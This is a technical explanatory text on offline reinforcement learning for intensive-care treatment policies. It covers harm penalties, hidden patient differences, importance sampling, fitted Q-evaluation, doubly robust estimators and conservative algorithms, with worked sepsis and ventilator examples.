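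Another theorem shows that if near-ties between the two best actions are rare, the learned policy causes about as much harm as the best penalised policy. This guarantee is relative, so if the best penalised policy harms 20% of patients, the learned one may harm about 20% too. The penalty is equivalent to a limit on total harm, but the limit that matches a given $\beta$ is the harm the resulting policy causes. A hospital that wanted to harm fewer than 5% of patients would have to try different values of $\beta$ until it found one that kept harm below that level.

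Li and colleagues applied the method to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, whose artificial records imitate real ones. Each record had 60 monthly measurements, and the data included four drug combinations. With $\rho$ at 0, the policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 7 lowered the outcome of the harm-aware policy from 5.32 to 5.10 and its harm rate from 0.122 to 0.065. Compared with ignoring harm, the strongest penalty reduced the estimated harm rate by about three quarters and the outcome by 16%.

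These figures call for caution because they come from reweighting the records one month at a time. This method keeps patients in the states that the recorded treatment led to, so it misses the new policy's effect on their later health. The recorded treatment scored worse on both measures (3.35 and 0.383), but the comparison assumed that doctors chose each drug combination with the same probability for every patient, regardless of condition. The published harm rates of the comparison policies are also identical for all three assumed correlations, although the formula makes harm depend on the correlation, so the results are a weak test of how much the assumed correlation matters.

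### Harm compared with what?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to this definition of harm because it can rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
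| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop disease resistant to the weak drugs | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection and the two kinds of recovery. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. A doctor who switched treatment whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for at least two thirds of patients.

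Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score each outcome and compare the averages, which can never produce a circle. With scores of 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. But averages do not show who loses. Li and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every action with the same alternative. The measured harm then depends heavily on the alternative. Weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment, but at most half compared with strong antibiotics. For a sepsis system with 25 doses, the most sensible alternative is probably the dose that the doctor would otherwise have given. An extension of the method allows this by measuring harm against a whole reference policy.

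### Patients who look alike

Some differences between patients do not appear in the state. Suppose two equally common types of patient have identical measurements. Each dose of a vasopressor restores blood pressure in 90% of type A and 30% of type B, so the success rate in the pooled records is 60%.

Suppose two patients have low pressure and have each had one earlier dose, which worked for the first patient and failed for the second. The first patient has a 75% chance of being type A, so the next dose will work with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. The second has only a 12.5% chance of being type A, so the next dose will work with a probability of 37.5%. Both patients are in the same recorded state, but the chance that the next dose works depends on the result of the earlier one, so the Markov assumption fails for the pooled data even though it holds within each type.

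A policy based only on the current state uses the 60% response rate for every patient. If another drug worked in 50% of patients of each type, the policy would keep giving the vasopressor to patients in whom it had just failed.

The problem arises because a patient's type persists. *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration with Clustered Data* (2025) shows that Q-learning can cope with an unrecorded influence shared by a group of patients if that influence varies independently from step to step. If it persists, the problem becomes partially observable, and most algorithms that assume a Markov decision process are no longer valid. Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, point out that methods that treat different patients as alike can give biased values for individuals, and that this bias can remain however many records there are.

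### Learning about the individual patient

One response is to add a compressed summary of the patient's past to the state, as Sun and Tang do for sepsis. Gazi and colleagues note that the whole history would always satisfy the Markov assumption, but it quickly becomes too large to learn from. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) learns such summaries from 47,144 intensive care stays, nearly seven times as many as in the largest earlier study of the problem.

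Memory requires many long records, and it helps only after the patient has responded to something. In the example, the two types of patient still look the same at the first dose of vasopressor. Zhao adds that a summary can predict a patient's course well and still omit the information that determines who benefits from a treatment. For instance, a network trained to predict blood pressure under usual care gains little accuracy from storing a patient's reaction to a drug that doctors rarely give twice.

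**Hidden-parameter models** represent the unrecorded differences between patients as a short list of numbers, $w$, that stays fixed for each patient. The transition probabilities become $p(s' \mid s, a, w)$. The program learns the general pattern from many earlier patients, then estimates only $w$ for a new one. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) tested this on simulated HIV patients with six blood markers, four treatment options and 22 hidden physiological parameters. The method found a near-optimal policy after one course of treatment in a new patient. A single model for all patients did worse, and one course gave too little data to model the patient from scratch.

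Killian and colleagues needed a large batch of records from varied patients, then an exploratory course of treatment in each new patient, starting from a randomly initialised policy. A patient with septic shock, unlike a simulated one, cannot start again after such a course. Records from other types of patient are a poor substitute for this exploration. In a simple navigation task with two types of environment, the model's uncertainty was three times as high for regions that it had explored only in the other type. The method also assumes that $w$ stays constant during treatment, which is doubtful in patients whose organs are failing.

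Developers can also sort patients into subgroups and learn a policy for each. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) groups patients by expected total reward, because patients whose bodies work differently do not need separate groups if that reward is the same. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows patients to change over time as well, and learns from the part of each record after the latest change. Both approaches need records long enough to show which group a patient belongs to.

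Larger groups provide more data but contain more varied patients. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this trade-off for data from several sources, and the trade-off applies equally when developers combine data from different hospitals. Miao and colleagues explain that smaller groups are also less likely to contain examples of the treatments that a new policy would choose.

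Partial pooling estimates a drug's effect on each patient by combining that patient's own responses with those of others. Suppose the effect varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1, and each measured response has random error with a standard deviation of 2. Using a known population average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1. Using only the patient's own responses gives an error of 4 after one response and 1 after four. The best weighted combination gives 0.8 after one response and 0.5 after four. It is better than either method alone, and its advantage is greatest when the patient has some data but not much.

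Miao and colleagues extend this idea to sequences of decisions. All patients share one model of the Q-values, which a few hidden numbers adjust for each patient. A penalty draws the numbers of similar patients together. If one patient never received a certain dose, the method can learn about it from others in the same subgroup. The method suits data with few people but long records, which is typical of health apps. Its guarantee still requires each subgroup's records to cover the states and treatments that the subgroup's best policy would reach.

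At the other extreme, a program can adapt to one patient alone if that patient provides enough feedback. In a diabetes simulator, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, adjusted each patient's insulin settings once a day from that day's glucose readings. They also tuned the learning algorithm to each patient by measuring how strongly past insulin doses had affected glucose. As a safeguard, each adjustment weighted the learned policy and a cautious fixed rule equally. This is possible in diabetes because a sensor measures glucose continuously and the dose can be corrected every day.

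Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, compared pooled, subgroup and personal policies on simulators of 70 sepsis patients, each fitted to one real patient's record. A simulator can run the same patient under two policies, a comparison that hospital records never contain. After 96 hours, the average organ-failure score (lower is better) was 7.3 under the pooled policy, 6.6 under the subgroup policies and 5.6 under the personal ones. Although the subgroup policies improved the average, 20 of the 70 patients did no better under them than under the pooled policy. When the policies could also choose the time of the next treatment, that number was 24.

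These results probably overstate what a hospital could achieve. Wang and colleagues formed the subgroups from complete patient records, including those of the test patients, and a newly admitted patient has no such record. They also trained each policy only once. When the programs learned offline, the benefit of subgroups depended on the algorithm. The subgroup policy beat the pooled one in all ten test patients with one algorithm, but in only four with another.

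### Chance and ignorance

If blood pressure stays low after a vasopressor, the patient may be of the type that seldom responds, or may be of the responsive type and have failed to respond by chance. A test that revealed the type would replace the 60% success rate with 90% for type A or 30% for the other type. More records without such a test would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Even if doctors knew every patient's type, the drug would still fail in 10% of type A patients, and nobody could predict which ones.

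Chance also changes the meaning of a harm rate. If all patients were identical and luck alone determined each one's outcome, independently under each treatment, the earlier mean benefit of 1 and standard deviations of 2 would still give a harm rate of 36%. The treatment would be the best choice for every patient, and no policy could avoid the harm without giving up the benefit. Yet Li and colleagues' penalty would reject the treatment once $\beta$ exceeded about 2.8. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* treats the outcome a particular patient would have had as something that data can reveal only under the extra assumption that it was fixed in advance. A high harm rate is a reason to look for measurements that predict who will be harmed, but it does not prove that any exist.

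Chance also slows learning. In intensive care, as *medR* (2026) notes, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best. The number of patients needed to see past this variation follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing 20% mortality from 18% takes about 6,040 patients per treatment, or roughly 6,300 if the planner cautiously uses the larger variance, at 20% mortality, for both groups.

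The AI Clinician's 17,083 patients would be enough for one such comparison if the two treatments had been assigned at random. At 6,300 patients per dose, 25 doses would require 157,500 patients, all in the same state. A patient who goes through twenty decisions does not count as twenty patients, because there is still only one outcome, survival or death. Generalising between similar states reduces the number of patients needed, but only if the doses work similarly in those states.

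Personal treatment rules need even more data. A trial needs about 25,000 patients per treatment to detect a two-percentage-point difference in a drug's effect on mortality between two equal halves of the population, about four times as many as it needs to detect an overall effect of that size. Researchers who split records into many patient types will therefore find plenty of apparent differences that are due to chance.

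### Objectives meant to add safety

Developers can build caution into the objective by limiting expected harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that keeps the harm rate below a chosen level without assuming a particular distribution of outcomes. The method applies to single decisions with two possible outcomes. It tries to identify the patients whom treatment could harm and leaves them untreated. A limit alone does not make a policy useful, since a program could meet a 5% limit by treating a random 5% of patients.

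Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, limit the worst-case harm of changing from an existing policy to a new one. They rank groups of patients by a priority score and move the highest-ranked groups straight to the treatment that is best for them. In their reanalysis of the I-SPY2 breast cancer trial, accounting for harm could change which treatments looked unpromising for which patients. However, a worst-case limit can keep many patients from switching to a better treatment. In the example with mortality of 20% and 18%, the worst-case harm rate is 18%. If nothing distinguished the patients, a 5% limit would allow only about 28% of them to switch to the treatment with the lower mortality.

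A limit on average harm can still permit a rare severe injury. If survival scores 100 and death 0, a limit of one point of expected loss per patient allows every patient to lose one point, but it also allows 1% of patients to die who would otherwise have lived. A limit on the harm rate does not account for severity, so a 5% limit would forbid a drug that gives 6% of patients a headache but allow one that kills 4%. Both limits apply to the population as a whole, so the patients harmed may all belong to one small group. A limit on harm summed over time also gives less weight to later harm if that harm is discounted. At Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, harm at the twentieth decision counts about a seventh as much as harm at the first.

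*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends considering separate criteria for subgroups or for the worst outcomes, because averages can hide poor results in rare patients. But applying separate criteria requires data on those patients. To be 95% confident that a treatment kills fewer than one in 1,000 members of a group, researchers would have to treat about 3,000 of them without any dying from it.

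Tail-risk measures summarise the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among a chosen share of patients with the worst results. Suppose one dose always scores 70, while a riskier one scores 100 in 80% of patients and 0 in the other 20%. The riskier dose has the higher average, 80, but it averages 0 among the worst 20% of results, so a policy that maximised CVaR at the 20% level would choose the dose that always scores 70.

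CVaR is less useful when the reward records only survival. If 18% of patients die under one treatment and 20% under another, the worst 10% of results are all deaths under both, so CVaR at 10% cannot distinguish the treatments. CVaR at 25% can, but it favours the same treatment as the ordinary average. Kallus considers the CVaR of individual treatment effects, which is the average effect on the patients whom a treatment harms most. This is closer to what a cautious doctor wants to know, but it has the same problem as the harm rate. In the same example, the data cannot show whether the treatment harmed none of the worst-affected tenth of patients or killed all of them.

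Another approach is to learn which treatments to avoid. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a **dead end** as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Its rule is to avoid each treatment with a probability proportional to its chance of leading to a dead end. This is easier to learn from the data than which of 25 doses is best, because the program only needs to recognise the dangerous ones, and doctors still choose among the rest. In records of septic patients, Fatemi and colleagues identified apparent dead ends and found that doctors had sometimes given treatments that the rule would avoid.

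Records cannot prove that a state is a dead end, because they contain only the treatments that doctors tried. A patient who died might have survived with a treatment that nobody tried in that state. Chance can also make a state look like a dead end. If patients in some state have a 60% risk of death, the first five will all die about 8% of the time. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses distributional RL to look for dead ends. Its data came from 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. If those deaths were spread evenly over 25 treatments, there would be about 33 for each treatment, and these would still have to be divided among the patients' states.

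## Theory: many possible treatments and few records of each

Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 actions. Each additional drug with five levels multiplies that number by five, so six treatments would make 15,625 actions, while the number of patients in the records stays the same. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, faced this problem with mechanical ventilators, whose settings include the size of each breath and the share of oxygen. Six settings, each divided into bands, gave 26,880 combinations. The records covered 12,572 patients and 1.25 million hours of ventilation, but only 1,870 of the combinations, or 7%, appeared in them.

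**Coverage** describes how well the records represent the actions that a new policy would take, in the states where it would take them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it by taking each combination of state and action and dividing its share of the new policy's decisions by its share of the recorded ones. If high doses of vasopressor for patients with failing kidneys would make up 5% of the new policy's decisions but make up 0.1% of the recorded ones, the ratio is 50. If the records contain no such decision, the ratio is infinite. The largest ratio over all states and actions, $C_\pi$, describes the policy's worst gap in coverage.

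Coverage depends on the state as well as the action. In the ventilator study, a plot of breath sizes looked similar for clinicians and a learned policy. But when Yousuf and colleagues accounted for the patient's condition and the other settings, the policy's choices were far from anything in the records.

A policy that copied the clinicians exactly would be fully covered by the records but could not improve on their results. To do better, it has to depart from their choices, which usually means choosing actions with fewer records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard algorithm, trained on sepsis records, that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm assigned low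 values to the treatments they received. The records held almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so nothing corrected the algorithm's higher estimate of how such patients would do.

Offering fewer actions makes learning easier but can distort the policy in another way. When Gottesman and colleagues limited the algorithm's choice to whether to ventilate a patient, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could choose. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

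### Reweighting the patients in the records

The oldest form of off-policy evaluation, **importance sampling**, gives more weight to patients in the records whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. If clinicians gave a dose to 25% of patients in some state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who received it stands for four. Over a whole stay, the ratios multiply:

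$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ the clinicians' policy and $T_i$ the number of decisions for patient $i$. With $G_i$ for that patient's total reward, the ordinary and the weighted estimates from $N$ patients are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

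The ordinary estimate is right on average if the data meet the two requirements from dynamic treatment regimes. The records must include some use of every treatment that the new policy would choose, and no unrecorded factor can influence both treatment and outcome. The probabilities in $\pi_b$ must also be correct, although researchers usually have to estimate them from the same records. The method does not need the Markov assumption if those probabilities take account of the patient's recorded history.

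Each patient's weight is a product over all of that patient's decisions. Suppose the new policy recommends one action in each state, every patient goes through 18 decisions, one every four hours, and clinicians choose the recommended action independently with the same probability each time. If that probability is 80%, $0.8^{18}$ or about 1.8% of patients received the recommended treatment throughout. All other patients have a weight of zero, because a single different action makes the product zero.

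| Agreement at each decision | Expected followers among 10,000 patients | Weight of each follower |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,972 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1,501 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 180 | 55.5 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 262,144 |

If about 80% of the 180 followers survived, the 95% margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points, too wide to detect most realistic benefits. At 50% agreement, there would probably be no followers. If one patient did follow the policy and survived, scoring 100, the ordinary estimate would be 262,144 × 100 / 10,000, or about 2,621, even though the maximum possible score is 100. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real records, with ordinary estimates outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude.

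The weighted estimate always stays on the scale, and many intensive care studies use it, including *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025). In the example with a single follower, it would be exactly 100, which looks more reasonable than 2,621 but still rests on one patient. The weighted estimate is also biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the number of patients grows.

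Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This reduces the variance if rewards arrive during treatment, as they do when a diabetes system scores every glucose reading. In sepsis, the only reward usually comes at the end, so it is still weighted by every decision in the stay.

Length of stay causes a further problem, because most patients whose treatment follows the policy throughout have short stays. If clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time at each decision, 41% of patients with four decisions follow it throughout, compared with 1.8% of those with 18. Sun and Tang therefore scaled the weights separately at each time step, among the patients still under treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients, on average, had received everything their learned policy recommended. Those patients stayed for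 an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

In the same study, a weighted per-decision estimate misleadingly ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above every alternative. Only patients who had received neither counted towards that policy's estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. Weighting can correct for this only if enough very sick patients also received neither treatment.

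One remedy is to evaluate a policy that spreads its probability over several actions, so that fewer patients have a weight of zero. In *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the recommended dose a probability of 99% and divided the rest among the other doses. They also capped the weights at 1,000. Both steps make the estimate more stable, but spreading the probability changes the policy being evaluated, and capping the weights introduces bias.

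### How many patients the estimate really uses

The **effective sample size** is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted records do. To derive it, suppose that patients' outcomes are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights as fixed. The variance of the weighted average is then $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, while the variance of a plain average of $n$ patients is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

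$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 180 if 180 followers all have a weight of 55.5, but only 1.2 if nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the measure to detect treatments that the records hardly cover. Gottesman and colleagues used the same name for a simpler measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight. The formula never gives more than that number.

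The number of followers and the effective sample size can differ greatly when patients differ. Suppose clinicians agree with the new policy 95% of the time for 5,000 mildly ill patients and 65% of the time for 5,000 severely ill ones. The average agreement is still 80%, but now about 1,988 patients follow the policy throughout, and only two of them are severely ill. Those two have weights of about 2,331 each and together carry half the total weight, so the effective sample size is about nine. A study that reported only the number of followers would greatly overstate its evidence about severe sepsis.

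Published effective sample sizes can be even lower. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated several policies on 500 patients kept out of training. The effective sample size was 1.0 for a neural network's policy and 2.1 for a language model's. A single patient carried almost all of the weight in the neural network's estimate, so the estimate was essentially that patient's outcome. The paper cites earlier work with an effective sample size of 3.33 among 2,531 admissions. In stroke records, Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of 0.21% of the cohort.

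Gottesman and colleagues recommend learning treatment policies that stay fairly close to clinicians' practice, partly because researchers can evaluate only such policies from records. This limits the possible benefit. They argue that the records can show which of doctors' current decisions work best, but cannot reveal an excellent treatment that nobody tried.

### Fitting a model of the policy's value

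**Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE)** avoids the long product of ratios by training a separate model of the Q-values of one fixed policy. It begins with arbitrary values $Q_0$. In each round it goes through every recorded transition, adds the reward to the discounted current value of the action that the new policy would take next, and fits a new model $f$ to these targets:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big[f(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_k\big(s', \pi(s')\big)\Big]^2$$

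After many rounds, the estimated value of the policy is the average of $Q(s_1, \pi(s_1))$ over patients' first states. FQE does not take a maximum over actions, so its estimate of the policy's value avoids the maximisation bias of Q-learning.

Unlike importance sampling, FQE can use the records of patients who followed the policy for only some of their decisions. Jiang and Xie illustrate this advantage with a problem that has one state and two actions, which the recorded policy chose at random. With 10,000 patients and 18 decisions each, the records would contain about 90,000 examples of each action, which is plenty to estimate its effect. But on average only 0.04 patients would have followed a policy that always takes the same action, and importance sampling can use only those patients. In their analysis, the error of importance sampling grows with $\sqrt{C_A^{H}/n}$, where $n$ is the number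 of patients, $H$ the number of decisions and $C_A$ the largest ratio of probabilities at a single decision. For a close relative of FQE, they prove an upper limit on the error that grows with $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. In this example, $C_A^{H}$ is 262,144 and $C_\pi$ is 2.

FQE relies on the Markov assumption to combine pieces of different patients' stays. If the recorded state leaves out something that matters, the combination may not be valid. Like Q-learning in the earlier two-state example, FQE can also diverge, even with unlimited data. To rule this out, theorists usually assume **Bellman completeness**, which means that one round of updating any values the model can represent produces values it can also represent. Jiang and Xie point out that a more flexible model can violate this condition more badly than a simpler one, so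 using a larger network may not solve the problem.

Poor coverage causes problems in practice. Yousuf and colleagues sorted the exact settings chosen by one of their ventilator policies into bands, then converted the bands back into exact values in four ways. FQE diverged or greatly overestimated the policy's value with three of these conversions, which had moved the settings much further from those in the records than the fourth did.

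Even so, a separate evaluation is much better than trusting the Q-values from training. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates. Rhee also cites a comparison by Tang and Wiens in which FQE's ranking of policies correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for the ranking by Q-values from training.

### Correcting the model with the patients who followed the policy

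A **doubly robust** estimator starts from a model such as the one FQE produces and uses importance weights to correct its errors. It works backwards through each patient's stay:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t \Big[r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of probabilities at decision $t$, $\hat Q$ is the model's estimate of the value of the action the patient received, and $\hat V$ is its estimate of the value of following the new policy. After the last decision, $D$ is 0, and the final estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all patients.

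Suppose clinicians make a single decision, whether to give a dose, and give it to 200 of 1,000 similar patients. The ratio for giving it to everyone is then 1 / 0.2 = 5. The model predicts 90% survival with the dose, but 80% of the recipients survived, so its errors average −10 percentage points. The correction is 200 × 5 × (−10) / 1,000 = −10, which lowers the estimate to 80%. If the model had predicted 80%, its errors would have averaged zero, and the correction would have been zero even with a wrong ratio. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is accurate if either the model or the clinicians' treatment probabilities are correct.

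The outcome model and the estimated treatment probabilities may both be wrong, and the probability ratios still multiply over many decisions. Where nobody received the recommended treatment, there are no data to correct the model's errors. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, survival scored +100 and death −100, with discounting, and clinicians' care was worth about 30. A value of 50 would have meant that no patient died, yet model-based estimates ran as high as 70. A doubly robust estimate that used the model inherited some of this overestimation and ranked the learned policy above the clinicians. The learned policy lost this lead when a weighted estimate was used without the model.

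Some studies, such as *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), report results from several estimators side by side. Disagreement between the estimators is a warning, but Zhao cautions that agreement does not show that their shared assumptions are true. None of them can evaluate a drug that does not appear in the records. In *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) propose giving such a drug to patients for a short time and combining their early responses with older long-term records. In simulations of HIV and sepsis, data from the first 10% of the treatment period were enough for accurate predictions. The method works only if early responses predict the final outcome well, and it exposes patients to the untested policy.

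Other studies avoid these estimators and plot mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the policy appears good. Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves from a policy of random doses and from one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were small, so the patients with the widest gaps were the sickest.

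### Algorithms that stay near the records

A developer can also deal with poor coverage during learning. **Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** estimates how often clinicians chose each action in each state, then removes the rare ones. A common version keeps an action only if its probability is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the most common action's. With $\tau$ at 0.5, if 30% of similar patients received the most common dose, doses given to at least 15% are kept. Q-learning then maximizes over only the remaining actions. The original proof shows that the method finds the best policy within the recorded actions, but it assumes a finite set of states in which the same action always has the same result, and no patient meets these conditions.

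**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** keeps all the actions but adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in the state, and the second is the average Q-value of the actions clinicians took. If the only recorded dose has an estimated value of 80 and an unrecorded one has an estimated value of 95, the penalty is about $15\alpha$. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the estimate for the unrecorded dose or raising the estimate for the recorded one. With a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guards against overestimating the policy but does not show that it is better than clinicians. The penalty also lowers the estimated value of good rare treatments,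 because it does not distinguish them from bad ones.

**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** estimates the value $V$ of each state from recorded actions only, giving more weight to actions with values above $V$ than to those below it. For example, suppose clinicians gave two doses equally often, with values of 70 and 90. If errors above $V$ count four times as much as errors below it, $V$ is 86, compared with a plain average of 80. In theory, increasing this ratio moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action, here 90. The policy then imitates clinicians' choices, giving most weight to those that turned out best. However, when a state has few patients, their records provide a poor estimate of which action is best.

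For continuous doses, a simpler method trains the policy to maximize the estimated value minus a penalty based on the squared distance between the policy's dose and the clinician's. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* uses this penalty, with a setting that controls its weight relative to the estimated value. The distance is only a rough guide to risk, because the same change in dose may be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another.

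Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping follows clinicians' choices where there are few records. It counts how often each action occurs in each state and sets a minimum, for example 50. Suppose clinicians gave dose A to 100 of 200 patients in some state, B to 60, C to 30 and D to 10. The new policy must keep C at 15% and D at 5%, but it can give the remaining 80% to whichever of A and B has the higher value. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the new policy is provably very unlikely to be worse than clinicians' care by more than a certain margin, which shrinks as the minimum count rises. Halving the margin requires a minimum count four times as high. A hospital is unlikely to assign dose D at random to one patient in 20, so in practice it makes more sense to leave rare cases to the doctor.

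Conservative algorithms can still move far from practice. Yousuf and colleagues compared IQL, a version of CQL with a strong penalty, and EDAC, which lowers values on which several networks disagree. In both columns, a higher number is better:

| Policy | Value estimated by FQE | Closeness to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

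The learned policies with higher FQE values differed more from the treatments in the records. EDAC may have found better ventilator settings, or FQE may have overestimated the value of settings that few patients had received. It is impossible to tell which from the records. Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians would be most likely to accept IQL's policy. To choose among versions of each policy, they kept the 10% closest to the records, then picked the one with the highest FQE value.

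None of these methods removes confounding, because confounding can occur even where coverage is excellent. For example, 1,000 patients might have identical recorded measurements, although doctors can see at the bedside that 500 of them are sicker. The doctors give a high dose to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others. If the dose makes no difference, and 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others die, mortality is 34% among patients who received the high dose and 16% among the rest. Each dose has 500 recipients, so a conservative algorithm would not avoid the low dose for lack of data. Importance sampling, FQE and a doubly robust estimator would all predict that giving everyone the low dose would cut mortality from 25% to 16%, but it would stay at 25%. Zhao likewise argues that CQL and IQL limit extrapolation but cannot recover an effect that the data do not identify.

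### Learning the effect of each drug separately

Another way to cope with many combinations is to assume that the drugs' effects add up. A **factored action space** treats each combination as a set of separate choices, and the Q-value becomes a sum with one term for each drug:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s, a_d)$$

Each term depends on the whole state but on the level of only one drug. The number of values to learn in each state falls from 25 to 9 with two drugs at five levels each, and from 15,625 to 25 with six. A patient who received a litre of fluid now contributes to the estimate for that volume regardless of the vasopressor dose.

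*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the sum is exact under three conditions. The state must divide, at least implicitly, into parts that each respond to one drug. The reward must be a sum over those parts, and the policy must choose each drug using only the part that responds to it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In sepsis they can hold only approximately. Fluid increases the blood returning to the heart and vasopressors narrow the vessels, but both raise blood pressure, and survival depends on all parts of the state together.

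Drug interactions break the sum. In this example each of two drugs helps on its own, but together they do harm:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Sum fitted to equal numbers of each | 57.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Sum fitted without any record of both | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

With records of all four choices, the fitted sum wrongly favours giving neither drug. The last row is more dangerous because, if doctors know that the combination is harmful and never use it, the records don't show the harm and the sum makes the combination look like the best choice. Interactions in the same direction as the drugs' separate effects do less damage. If the true value of both together were 90, the fitted sum would put it at 85, which is too low but still the highest of the four.

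Tang and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator with three treatments, each either given or withheld. Two of the treatments affected blood pressure, so the conditions did not fully hold. With fewer than 5,000 simulated patients, the factored method found better policies than a method that learned each combination separately. With more patients, the separate-combination method caught up and eventually did better, because extra data reduces chance error but not the factored method's error from ignoring an interaction. The factored method's advantage was largest when the records rarely or never contained the best combination.

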